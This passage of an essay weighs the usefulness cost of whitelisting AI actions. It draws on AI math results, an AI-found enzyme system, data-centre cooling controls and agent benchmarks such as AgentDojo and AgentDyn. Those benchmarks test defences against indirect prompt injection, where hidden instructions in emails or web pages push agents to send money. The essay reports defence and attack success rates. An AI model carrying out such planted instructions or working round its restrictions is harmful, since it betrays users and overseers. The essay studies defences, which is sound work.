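GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that Adamczewski and Bloom tested before its release, resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. Some of its answers went against what mathematicians had expected. Erdős had asked how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if no two subsets of them have the same sum. Using powers of two makes the largest number half of 2ⁿ, and other constructions had lowered it to about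 0.22 of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes. Erdős and two colleagues also suspected that a certain kind of infinite network exists however strict a particular condition on it is. Astra proved that no such network can exist once the condition is strict enough.

For the other discoveries, one can only guess that the looser whitelists would have done no harm. Here they were in force, and the models still produced unforeseen results. Adamczewski and Bloom did not run the models without the restrictions, so nobody knows how much more the models might have done. There is a hint about the effect of tools from OEIS Open, a related benchmark of conjectures about number sequences, where neither the library of papers nor a more elaborate agent raised accuracy above that of a basic agent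 with minimal tools.

The narrow channel did exclude some useful work. A model may find a correct argument but fail to put it into Lean, often because the argument relies on standard results that Lean's library lacks. Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. Comparator also doesn't count a proof that a conjecture would imply some famous unsolved problem, though mathematicians would often regard such a proof as settling the matter. A person reading an informal proof could have accepted either kind of work.

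According to Epoch AI's tracking page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published that release, 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, on 6 October 2026. All came from a model OpenAI had not made public. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Most came from one fixed procedure, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names exceptions, including a result on the Riemann zeta function whose text a human had edited.

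About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians have to check the rest by working through the text. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 others, some to repair proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among the proofs that Lean has not checked.

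Lean also has limits, because it checks only the formal proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial and a wrong proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², then asked for that proof in Lean. Astra found the right factorisation and returned a valid Lean proof, so a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have believed that the original proof was correct.

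Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the written proof and the Lean version of OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI announced the solution in September. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that, according to the company, the model took 88 hours to solve the problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the result. At one step, the paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean version does not verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* adds that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models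 may have found two distinct proofs.

A Lean proof also doesn't show whether an idea is new. OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, all with complete Lean proofs, according to Quartz (2026). Scientific American reported that experts then found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from the recent literature without proper citation. Earlier, in October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that Bloom did not know about, so even a whitelist of published precedents would have allowed those solutions.

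AI may sometimes find new questions as well as new answers. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the problems in the 722 manuscripts, because they were so specific or went against expert opinion, and suggested that the model had posed them. OpenAI did not respond when a magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, a list of approved problems would have blocked those results even if it placed no limits on the proofs. Bloom's test could not have revealed this drawback because he chose all the problems. He and Adamczewski note that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

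OpenAI's next announcement, on 26 October, included results with and without a public check. It released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. The proof was formalized in Lean the day after the model produced it, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*. OpenAI also said its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Both results could have passed through a text-only channel, although the second would still have been slow to read.

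### A disputed enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an uncharacterised system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system shares some features with CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that biologists adapted for editing genes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's scientists had asked Claude to search a DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, then narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

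The people involved had specified the database and the kind of enzyme, but not what would count as interesting. Nobody knows how to write a program that scores how interesting an answer is, so scientists had to judge the find themselves. Their judgement is still provisional. Anthropic's researchers have not established what the system does or shown that it can edit genes, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary.

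Its novelty is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had studied the same system for four years but had not yet published, and that it had shared key findings with Claude while using it for code and manuscripts. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that material. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no earlier publication describing the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme and claims as new only the pattern beside it. The article found no established evidence that the company had used Mestre's work.

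A whitelist of published systems would have blocked this search from reporting anything new. But if Mestre is right, this would only have delayed the discovery, because his group would presumably have published eventually. A whitelist can therefore reduce an AI's usefulness by less than the value of what the AI would have found, since people may find it too.

### Where the pattern holds and where it doesn't

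The table gives the least strict type of whitelist that would have blocked each discovery. The ranking runs from a restricted output channel, the least strict, to a list of precedents, the strictest.

| Discovery | Fixed in advance | New | Checked by | Blocked by a list of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Rules of Go | A move that experts would have rejected | The rest of the game | Precedents |
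| AlphaGo Zero's play | Rules of Go | Strategy learned without human games | Match results | Precedents |
| NASA's antenna | Wire segments and bends | The shape | Simulator, then measurement | Precedents |
| Thompson's circuit | 100 cells of a chip | Use of stray physical effects | Trials on the chip | Building blocks, if it covered how cells interact |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix method | Editable code, evaluator | A method with 48 multiplications | Algebra | Building blocks, if it allowed only real numbers; otherwise precedents |
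| Astra's Erdős proofs | Statements, three axioms | Proofs, some against expectation | Comparator | Precedents |
| OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts | Mostly one fixed procedure | Claimed proofs | Mathematicians, so far in part | Precedents |
| Anthropic's enzyme system | Database, type of enzyme | A pattern beside a known enzyme | Scientists, so far in part | Precedents |

A restricted output channel would have blocked none of these discoveries, and a sensible list of building blocks would have allowed most of them. A defender of whitelists would predict this, and it means that the strongest form of the objection applies mainly to lists of precedents. The checkers fit that prediction less well, because for the unformalised manuscripts and the enzyme system, the AI's output went through a restricted channel to people who are still working out whether it is right.

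The enzyme system also shows that some discoveries require experiments. The agents could find the pattern by reading a database, but learning what the system does requires putting it into cells and observing the result. If an AI behind a strict output channel needed a thousand such experiments, each chosen based on the last, the delay might matter more than any list of permitted molecules.

Thompson's circuit is a clearer counter-example, because the search itself ran on physical hardware. If he had scored his candidates in a simulator of digital logic, evolution could not have used the stray effects, because the simulator would not have included them. A rule that allows an AI to act only in simulation therefore prevents any discovery that depends on something the simulator leaves out. His experiment was safe because a chip sorting tones on a bench can't hurt anyone, whereas an AI running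 a chemical plant could.

A firm can rarely check a strategy without trying it. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* presents a formal model of a market in which every firm lets an AI choose its strategy. Each AI chooses from a catalogue that may hold trillions of business models, and it learns only from the ones it tries. Eventually each AI predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly, so it stops trying new ones. Better options go unused because the AI misjudged them early and never collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. The search can restart when a manager adds a new kind of business model, but managers who are already making good money have little reason to add one.

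The catalogue works like a whitelist, but this supports the objection less than it might seem to. The AIs in the model stop trying new options long before they run out of permitted ones, so a longer list would not be enough by itself. The model also assumes, without demonstrating it, that people can think of business models outside the catalogue and AIs cannot. It describes no real firm, and the paper reports no known case of an AI deployed as a strategist from start to finish. So there is good reason to expect counter-examples in business strategy, but no documented discovery provides one yet.

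### Failures nobody announced and discoveries nobody made

Companies announce their successes, a complaint the mathematician Terence Tao made in a 2026 lecture, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. The OpenAI releases illustrate it. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success before the August announcement, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many. For the October release, OpenAI did give a rough total of 4,000 problems, but Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved ones too. Dividing the 372 groups of results by 4,000 would not give a success rate, because one group may cover several problems and OpenAI left out results it considered minor.

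Bloom's 68 conjectures include the failures as well as the successes, so they give a proper success rate, which was 3%. Astra left 63 unsolved even after more than $220,000 of computing across all attempts. The low rate weakens the case for unforeseen solutions less than it seems to, because the usefulness cost depends on the best result rather than the average, and one important proof can be worth many failed attempts. But a reader who saw only the announcements would greatly overestimate how often a less restricted search succeeds.

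Selection may partly explain the pattern in the table. A discovery becomes famous once others are satisfied that it is real, and that happens fastest where there is an easy and reliable check. Developers also choose problems that come with an evaluator, because a system like AlphaEvolve can't work without one. If an AI had an excellent idea for running a hospital, no Comparator could confirm it, and it might take years for anyone to notice that the idea was good. So most celebrated discoveries could have come through narrow channels even if most of the value of advanced AI lay in work that has no such channel.

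The record doesn't show discoveries that a restriction prevented. If a laboratory had confined its AI to known antenna shapes, it would have got a decent antenna, and nobody would have known that the one shaped like a paper clip was possible. Even Epoch's carefully controlled test has this gap, since a model may have found a correct argument but run out of budget while trying to write it in Lean, and it would score the same as if it had found nothing.

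## Experiments on agents restricted to permitted tools and plans

Researchers can give an AI agent the same ordinary computer tasks with and without a restriction and measure how far its success rate falls. Nobody made a similar comparison for NASA's antenna search by rerunning it under a stricter whitelist to see what the engineers would have missed.

Researchers designed most of these experiments to test defences against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Restricting the agent limits the damage, because an agent that can only read messages can't carry out a hidden instruction to send money.

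The agents are language models that act through tools, which are functions for jobs such as opening a file or paying a bill. A list of permitted tools gives the agent building blocks to combine as it likes, while a list that also fixes the order of the steps is closer to a single approved plan. In most of these experiments, a language model writes a new list for each task from the user's request alone. An unforeseen step is therefore one that this model didn't predict a few minutes earlier, even if many people would have.

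### Tasks an agent can plan in advance

AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for this research, has 97 short tasks set in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and chat service. One task asks the agent to pay the bill described in a certain file. It is clear from the request that the agent must open the file and then send the money, so a whitelist of those two tools permits everything it needs. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that only 6 of the 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it finds along the way. A restriction that made the agent fail only those six would lower its success rate by just 6.2 percentage points.

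Restrictions therefore reduce usefulness only slightly on AgentDojo. CaMeL, one of the strictest defences, has a language model turn the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data. It then runs that program with tight controls on where data may go. Li and colleagues report that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while task success stays high.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Sapien*, measured the cost with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They compared an unrestricted agent with one limited to a list of permitted tools for each task, and with one under their own system, Sapien, which writes more detailed rules. Depending on the model, the agent completed zero to two fewer of the 97 tasks with the tool list, and one to five fewer with Sapien.

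SkillGuard applies a whitelist to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people download to teach an agent a job, such as editing Word documents. Each skill gets a list of the permissions it needs, and SkillGuard is meant to block anything not on the list. Pan, Sun and colleagues (*SkillGuard*, 2026) tested it on three agents. The agents completed the legitimate task in 108 of 124 runs (87.1%) without SkillGuard and 100 of 124 (80.6%) with it.

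The average hides a large difference between agents. Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code completed exactly as many tasks as before, while OpenAI's Codex CLI fell from 40 successes in 41 runs to 32. The same lists therefore cost two agents nothing and the third a fifth of its successes. Pan and colleagues suggest that some lists lacked permissions the work required. Codex may have taken routes that the people writing the lists hadn't expected, although they had unusually good information. Two of the researchers wrote a list for each skill independently, and they could run the skill first to see what it did. (The runs also contained hidden malicious instructions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the restriction on innocent work.)

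People seem able to foresee the general kinds of object an agent will need. Pan and colleagues defined 21 kinds for which an agent might need permission, including files, web pages and software packages. Of the 1,408 objects they found in 1,260 published skills, 1,407 fitted one of these kinds. Predicting which of them a particular agent will need for a particular job is harder.

### Why a finer list can cost less

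Whitelisting doesn't have to make agents much less useful on long tasks. The Google researchers also tested Sapien on a second benchmark, Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks that can take dozens of steps, spread over 32 applications with more than 600 tools. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agent under Sapien came within 4% of the unrestricted agent's success rate. Four models each attempted the same 20 randomly chosen tasks, and completed 43 of 80 runs under Sapien and 45 of 80 without it.

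The simple tool list did worse than Sapien with every model except Claude Opus 5, even though Sapien restricts the agent much more closely. A tool list can only permit a tool for every purpose or forbid it altogether. In one AgentDojo task, a user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list from an email. The model writing the whitelist left out the tool for sending email, on the grounds that the user hadn't asked for any emails and that the tool could leak private data. The agent failed because one item on the to-do list required a reply.

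Sapien handled the same task by leaving a gap in its rules. Once the agent had read the to-do list, a language model filled the gap with rules that let the agent send email only to the person who had written the list. Sapien's rules can also depend on what the agent has already seen. For example, if a user wants to refund whoever paid them last week, the agent may send money only after looking up the transactions, and only to a person and for an amount that appear there.

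The finer rules also gave better protection. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had taken full control of the agent and checked whether any permitted sequence of actions would achieve the attacker's goal. The tool lists ruled out 32% of the full set of Toolathlon attacks, and Sapien ruled out 65%. So a whitelist that permits a dangerous tool under narrow conditions can be both safer and more useful than one that permits or forbids the tool outright.

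When Sapien made an agent fail, the cause was often trivial. The model writes the rules without access to the data, so they are based on guesses about how the data will look. In one case the rules were written for an entry called "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury". On Toolathlon the agents usually recovered from such mistakes, and resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. They recovered less often on AgentDojo, where an allowed action followed only 17 of 54 blocked ones. The blocked action there was usually the purpose of the task, such as changing a payment, and the agent had no other way to achieve it.

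Task success rates also don't measure time. Toolathlon tasks took an average of 679 seconds under Sapien and 548 seconds without any policy. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the rules took more than half of the total time.

### The tool that Sapien's test left out

Toolathlon normally gives agents a tool that runs any Python program they write. Tiffany and colleagues removed it from every condition, including the one with no policy, because it would have given agents nearly unlimited powers. This is sensible for comparing policies, but it means the "unrestricted" agent had already lost its most flexible tool. The measured loss of usefulness under Sapien therefore doesn't include the effect of removing that tool.

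Tiffany and colleagues say the removal affected a handful of tasks. If it affected five, and the agents had no other way to do them, the removal alone caused a drop of 4.6 percentage points, about as much as the largest drop Sapien itself could have added.

For original work, the missing tool could matter far more. AlphaEvolve's discoveries were programs, and the system found them by running thousands of candidates. Adamczewski and Bloom let their models run any command inside a sealed container and restricted only what came out of it. Sapien instead checks each action as the agent takes it. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that its checks can't tell whether an arbitrary program does what the user wants, and that systems of this kind work best when agents have narrow tools. But an agent with only narrow tools has fewer ways to do something nobody planned, and this limitation will barely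 affect its score on a benchmark of office tasks.

### Restrictions that raise the success rate

Some restrictions improve results. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, added fixed checks to agents with specialised jobs. An airline's agent, for instance, could cancel a ticket only if it belonged to the customer asking. Without the checks, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 52% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model, job and tools, even though their instructions contained the full rules.

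With the checks in place, GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72% on 100 tasks for an in-car assistant. On 50 airline tasks, GPT-5's rate rose from 68% to 70% and GPT-4o's from 36% to 48%, but neither increase was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues examined the agents' records and suggest that a blocked action often helps an agent recover, because the check returns a message explaining what was wrong and the agent tries something else instead of finishing with a bad result.

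This doesn't make the usefulness cost negative, because the unrestricted agents could have reached the same results and simply missed them.

However, most of these checks weren't the kind of whitelist that worries critics. The airline and car agents had the same tools throughout, and the checks prevented misuse of them. Some of the airline's customers also sought refunds they weren't entitled to, so refusing was correct, and blocking the refund presumably helped the agent's score.

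Hong and colleagues' third benchmark, 300 tasks with medical records, is closer to a test of whitelisting. The agent first had two general tools that let it write its own requests to read or change the database. With these, GPT-5 completed 64% of the tasks and broke rules in 39% of them. When the researchers replaced the general tools with eight specific ones, success dropped to 59% and rule-breaking to 23%. Adding the checks raised success to 67% and ended the rule-breaking that the checks covered. The narrower set of tools may therefore have lowered success, and the checks more than made up for this, although the difference between 64% and 67% could be chance.

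### Tasks whose steps emerge during the work

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn because they suspected that AgentDojo made restrictive defences look better than they were. If an agent can plan nearly every task from the request alone, a defence can hold it to its first plan with almost no loss of usefulness.

AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, everyday chores and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each task requires the agent to revise its plan and includes at least one helpful instruction in the data the agent reads. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. In a typical case, the agent reaches an online checkout and reads that the shop has emailed a one-time password. It then has to read the user's email, although the request was only about shopping. On GitHub, an agent that tries to upload code may find that it must first download someone else's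 changes.

Li and colleagues tested ten defences. Four of them restrict what the agent may do:

- Tool Filter selects the tools that look relevant to the request before work begins, and the agent can't use any others. This is a whitelist in the plainest sense.
- CaMeL fixes the whole program in advance. It amounts to a whitelist with one plan on it.
- Progent also controls which tools the agent may use, but a language model can rewrite its rules as the work goes on. It is a whitelist with expansion built in, though nobody gathers evidence of safety before each addition.
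- DRIFT starts from a plan and derives limits from it, then uses a second component to allow some departures. This resembles conservative planning more than a strict whitelist.

With GPT-4o and no attack, the agent completed 32 of 60 tasks (53.3%) when unrestricted, 18 under DRIFT, 5 under Tool Filter, 4 under Progent and none under CaMeL. Li and colleagues also ran the test on eleven other models. The table gives task success rates without attacks for six of the twelve.

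| Model | Unrestricted | Tool Filter | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0% | 0% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 1.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 0% | 16.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 23.3% | 0% | 8.3% | 36.7% | 0% |

Tool Filter usually failed because it had left out a tool that didn't seem necessary at the start, such as the one for reading email. Progent could change its rules but still did badly. According to Li and colleagues, it had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until the agent had almost nothing useful left. Allowing a whitelist to grow therefore doesn't guarantee usefulness if the revisions are poor.

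Better models didn't solve the problem. Under Tool Filter, GPT-4o failed 27 tasks that it could complete unrestricted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 43 that it could complete unrestricted. These results fit the earlier argument that whitelisting sacrifices more usefulness as an AI gets better at finding solutions, although all these models are well behind the best of late 2026.

The last row of the table shows the opposite effect. Qwen3 235B, a weaker model on these tasks, completed 14 of them on its own and 22 under DRIFT. Perhaps making a plan at the start helped it keep track of a long task. For most of the models, DRIFT reduced usefulness the least of the four restrictions. Three people worked on both AgentDyn and DRIFT, but AgentDyn still concludes that DRIFT, like the other restrictions, loses far too much usefulness.

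### How much weight AgentDyn can bear

AgentDyn shows that a whitelist written from the request alone can fail almost completely when something unexpected comes up during the task, but it doesn't show how often that happens in practice. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that require a change of plan, so CaMeL, which can't change its plan, was almost certain to score zero.

How much a tool list reduces an agent's usefulness overall depends on how much of its work can't be planned in advance. Suppose the list lowers the success rate by 1 percentage point on tasks that the agent can plan in advance and by 45 points on the others, roughly as tool lists did on AgentDojo and AgentDyn with GPT-4o or newer models. The overall success rate then falls by less than 4 points if 6% of the work is unpredictable, and by 23 points if half of it is. Neither benchmark measures this proportion in real offices,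 and it surely varies by job.

Li and colleagues also told every agent to finish its tasks without asking the user for confirmation. Without this instruction, agents often stopped at an unexpected step to ask for approval and got no further. The instruction is reasonable for a test that runs without people, but it prevents agents from asking the user, which Turner's defence of whitelists relied on. A user who had just ordered something online could easily have approved a request to read the password email, so agents might recover some of the lost success by asking.

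Whitelists weren't the only defences that made agents less useful. ProtectAI, a detector that screens data for malicious instructions, reduced GPT-4o's score from 53.3% to zero because it couldn't distinguish harmful instructions from helpful ones, such as a notice telling the agent to log in. Such a detector is more like a blacklist, since it is designed to block only what is bad. Moving from a whitelist to a blacklist therefore doesn't ensure that an agent will be useful.

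The restrictions also added less security for some newer models. Without them, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's instructions in 37.8% of the test cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 0.9%. Tool Filter therefore prevented only a handful of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model completed none of its tasks under it. Li and colleagues caution that their attacks were weak against the latest models, and attacks they devised specially for the benchmark did somewhat better, at 3.0%. The restriction might be more useful against a more determined attacker, but it would still stop the agent from completing those tasks.

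### Learning the list from past work

If the problem is that the list-writer lacks experience with the task, records of earlier work might supply it. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *RATION* at the AI company Perplexity and two universities. Their system sorts past requests into categories and records which tools agents used for each category. A new request gets the tool list for its category. For example, if agents asked to buy something usually had to read the user's email too, the list for purchases will include the email tool.

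RATION also limits the total number of actions and the amount of text the agent processes. It normally sets each limit so that 95% of past runs would have stayed within it. An agent that exceeds a limit has to reconsider what it is doing, and can then continue with the limit raised by half. Du and colleagues report that RATION kept the success rate of attacks to 1.4% or less on AgentDyn, AgentDojo and a third benchmark, while the agents still completed many of their tasks. The developers were evaluating their own system, but the result suggests that much of the loss on AgentDyn came from poorly informed lists rather than from having a list at all.

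A list drawn from past work doesn't help much with inventions, because it permits the tools agents have needed before, and no past work shows which tools a new invention will need. Du and colleagues handle unfamiliar requests by permitting all the available tools. This keeps the agent useful, but it removes that part of the whitelist for new kinds of task, where people know least about what could go wrong. RATION still enforces any limits the user stated, such as the recipient of an email, and the totals still apply.

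### Approving each step instead of the whole plan

A list can also go wrong because someone has to write it too early. At AgentDyn's checkout, Tool Filter has to select the permitted tools before anyone has seen the shop's message about the password. MONA, the Google DeepMind training method that rewards an AI only for steps an overseer rates highly in advance, places the judgement later, when the AI has reached the situation in which it would take the step. The message would already be on the screen, and an overseer who could read it would see why the AI should open the email.

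So MONA should lose less than a whitelist written in advance on tasks that only contain surprises. It would still give up steps like Move 37, whose value the overseer can't see even when the AI takes them. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments couldn't measure that loss, because in all of them the plan the overseer failed to reward was a way of cheating. Measuring it would require a task where a long plan that baffles the overseer is honest and works better than the plans the overseer rewards.

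### The tasks have known answers

The agent benchmarks have a similar gap, because whoever set each task already knew what a correct result would look like. AgentDojo compares the final state of its simulated world, or the agent's actions, with a specification. Toolathlon runs a script that compares the agent's files with correct ones. Li and colleagues planted the surprises in AgentDyn, such as the password email, so only the agent and the list-writer didn't expect them.

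In the formula for the usefulness cost, the value V(x) of a result is 1 if it matches the expected answer and 0 if it doesn't, so a restricted agent that finds an ordinary solution scores the same as an unrestricted agent that finds a brilliant one. A checker might even fail the brilliant solution for not matching. If most of the value of advanced AI comes from a few extraordinary results, as in the heavy-tailed case, a whitelist could lose nearly all of that value without lowering the measured success rate.

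The measured drops in usefulness can also overstate the loss of novel solutions. When Tool Filter stopped an agent from reading a password, it didn't block a new idea, and the user could have given the agent the password or added one tool to the list.

To measure directly how much invention a whitelist prevents, researchers would have to give the same model the same unsolved problems with and without the whitelist, and compare the best results. Adamczewski and Bloom ran only the restricted half of this experiment. Running both halves would be expensive because success is rare. GPT-6 Astra solved about 3% of their conjectures at the first attempt. If a stricter list cut that to 1.5%, a conventional test would need roughly 1,500 problems under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At up to $300 a problem, the two conditions together could cost $900,000. Problems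 with graded scores, like the scheduling and matrix tasks that AlphaEvolve worked on, would probably need far fewer attempts, because researchers could compare how good the solutions were instead of counting rare successes.

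## Narrow whitelists where errors are catastrophic

Nobody has measured how much invention a whitelist prevents, but developers still have to decide where to use one. A defender of whitelists can concede that an AI should work freely on most tasks, and argue for a strict list only where a mistake would be very large or impossible to undo. In those cases, the defender argues, preventing the mistake matters more than the lost usefulness.

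### The break-even risk

Whether it is worth paying depends on how likely an off-list option is to go wrong. Suppose an option is worth G more than the best listed option if it works and L less if it fails, and that it fails with probability d. On average, allowing it brings:

expected benefit = (1 − d) × G − d × L

This is positive only when d is below G / (G + L). If G is 1 and L is 9, people should allow the option only when the risk of failure is below 10%. If L is 999, the limit drops to 0.1%, and showing that a risk is that low takes a great many trials.

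The limit depends on the ratio of G to L, so high stakes alone don't justify a whitelist. A new treatment during a pandemic might have a G of 100 and an L of 900, and the limit would again be 10%. The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 1, so anyone who could not recover from losing 100 should set the limit lower.

The quantity d is the chance that an option *the AI has chosen* is harmful. It is easy to confuse this with the share of harmful options overall, which can be much lower. In the earlier example, a flawed objective made ten disasters among a million options look best, so d was 100% even though only 0.001% of the options were disasters.

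### When a loss cannot be undone

The formula assumes that people must decide now, but they can often wait and learn more. Trying the option is usually the quickest way to learn if a mistake would be easy to reverse. If a mistake can't be reversed, trying the option may incur the whole of L, so waiting becomes more attractive.

Suppose a year of study would reveal for certain whether the option is harmful, but the delay would forfeit 10% of the gain. People who wait get 0.9 × G if the option is good and nothing if it is harmful, because they drop it. Acting at once is better than waiting only when d is below 0.1G / (0.1G + L), which makes the limit roughly ten times stricter.

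| Loss if it fails (gain = 1) | Highest acceptable risk if people must decide now | Highest acceptable risk if they can wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If the loss is 9 and the risk is 5%, acting at once brings 0.5 on average, so it passes the first test, but waiting brings 0.855.

Real studies are less conclusive than this one, and somebody has to carry them out. If a list excludes an option for a year and nobody examines it, people have given up a year's gain for nothing. The loss from delay can also be irreversible. A patient who dies this year loses the entire benefit of a drug that chemists approve next year.

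### Cooling Google's data centres

Google tried something close to a narrow whitelist in 2018. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google and DeepMind gave an AI direct control of the cooling in several of the data centres that ran services such as Search, Gmail and YouTube. The AI was a set of neural networks that predicted how a cooling plant would behave, and it had little in common with the general-purpose agents of 2026.

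Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. It discarded any of the billions of possible actions whose predicted effects had low confidence. This resembles conservative planning, since a model's predictions tend to be least certain for actions unlike any in its data. The AI checked the remaining actions against safety limits set by the operators and chose the one predicted to use the least energy. A separate control system at the data centre then checked the instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI broke a limit, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state, and the operators could return to their ordinary rules at any time.

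The limits therefore worked like a list of building blocks. The operators set the plant's operating range, and the AI could combine settings freely within it.

When the AI first took control, it improved energy efficiency by 12% over the historical baseline. Nine months later the improvement was around 30%, which Gamble and Gao attribute to more data. The AI also surprised the operators by using cold winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. They had already learned from an earlier version, which only made recommendations, to spread the load over more equipment.

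None of this measures how much the restrictions reduced the AI's usefulness, because the 30% is what it achieved under them. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that they deliberately kept the AI to a narrower range than they could have, giving up some energy savings for safety. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured but gave no figure for the additional savings.

The earlier system is a weak baseline for estimating how much the restrictions reduced savings. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), that version, which only made recommendations, had saved around 40%. This is ten percentage points more than the later system saved, but people vetted every action in the earlier version, and the two figures may not describe the same plants or conditions. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) gives the older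 figure as "up to" 40%, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised it for a lack of peer review and reproducibility.

Cooling suits a narrow whitelist unusually well. The possible gain is limited, since an AI that already saves 30% of the energy can save at most the other 70%, and most of that is physically impossible to save. The possible loss is much larger. Suppose an off-list tactic would save an extra dollar every five minutes, and an overheated hall would cost a million dollars. The tactic would break even if each decision carried about a one-in-a-million risk of overheating the hall. An AI that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so at that risk it would overheat the hall about once every nine and a half years.

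The plant also had a safe fallback. When the AI found no acceptable action, the old rules still worked.

### What the limits got wrong

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of writing such limits. It describes a later system that adapted Google's approach to a university campus and to a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and the usual controller, a set of rules supplied by the building-management company Trane, ran the cooling on alternate days. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept the occupants about as comfortable.

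At one of the sites, the AI could adjust 12 things, each within a set range. For example, it could set a chiller's water temperature between 40 and 52°F, or run one to three cooling towers. It also had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. The facility managers could easily tell when something was wrong with a given situation, but they found it very hard to list every constraint in advance because they had never needed to.

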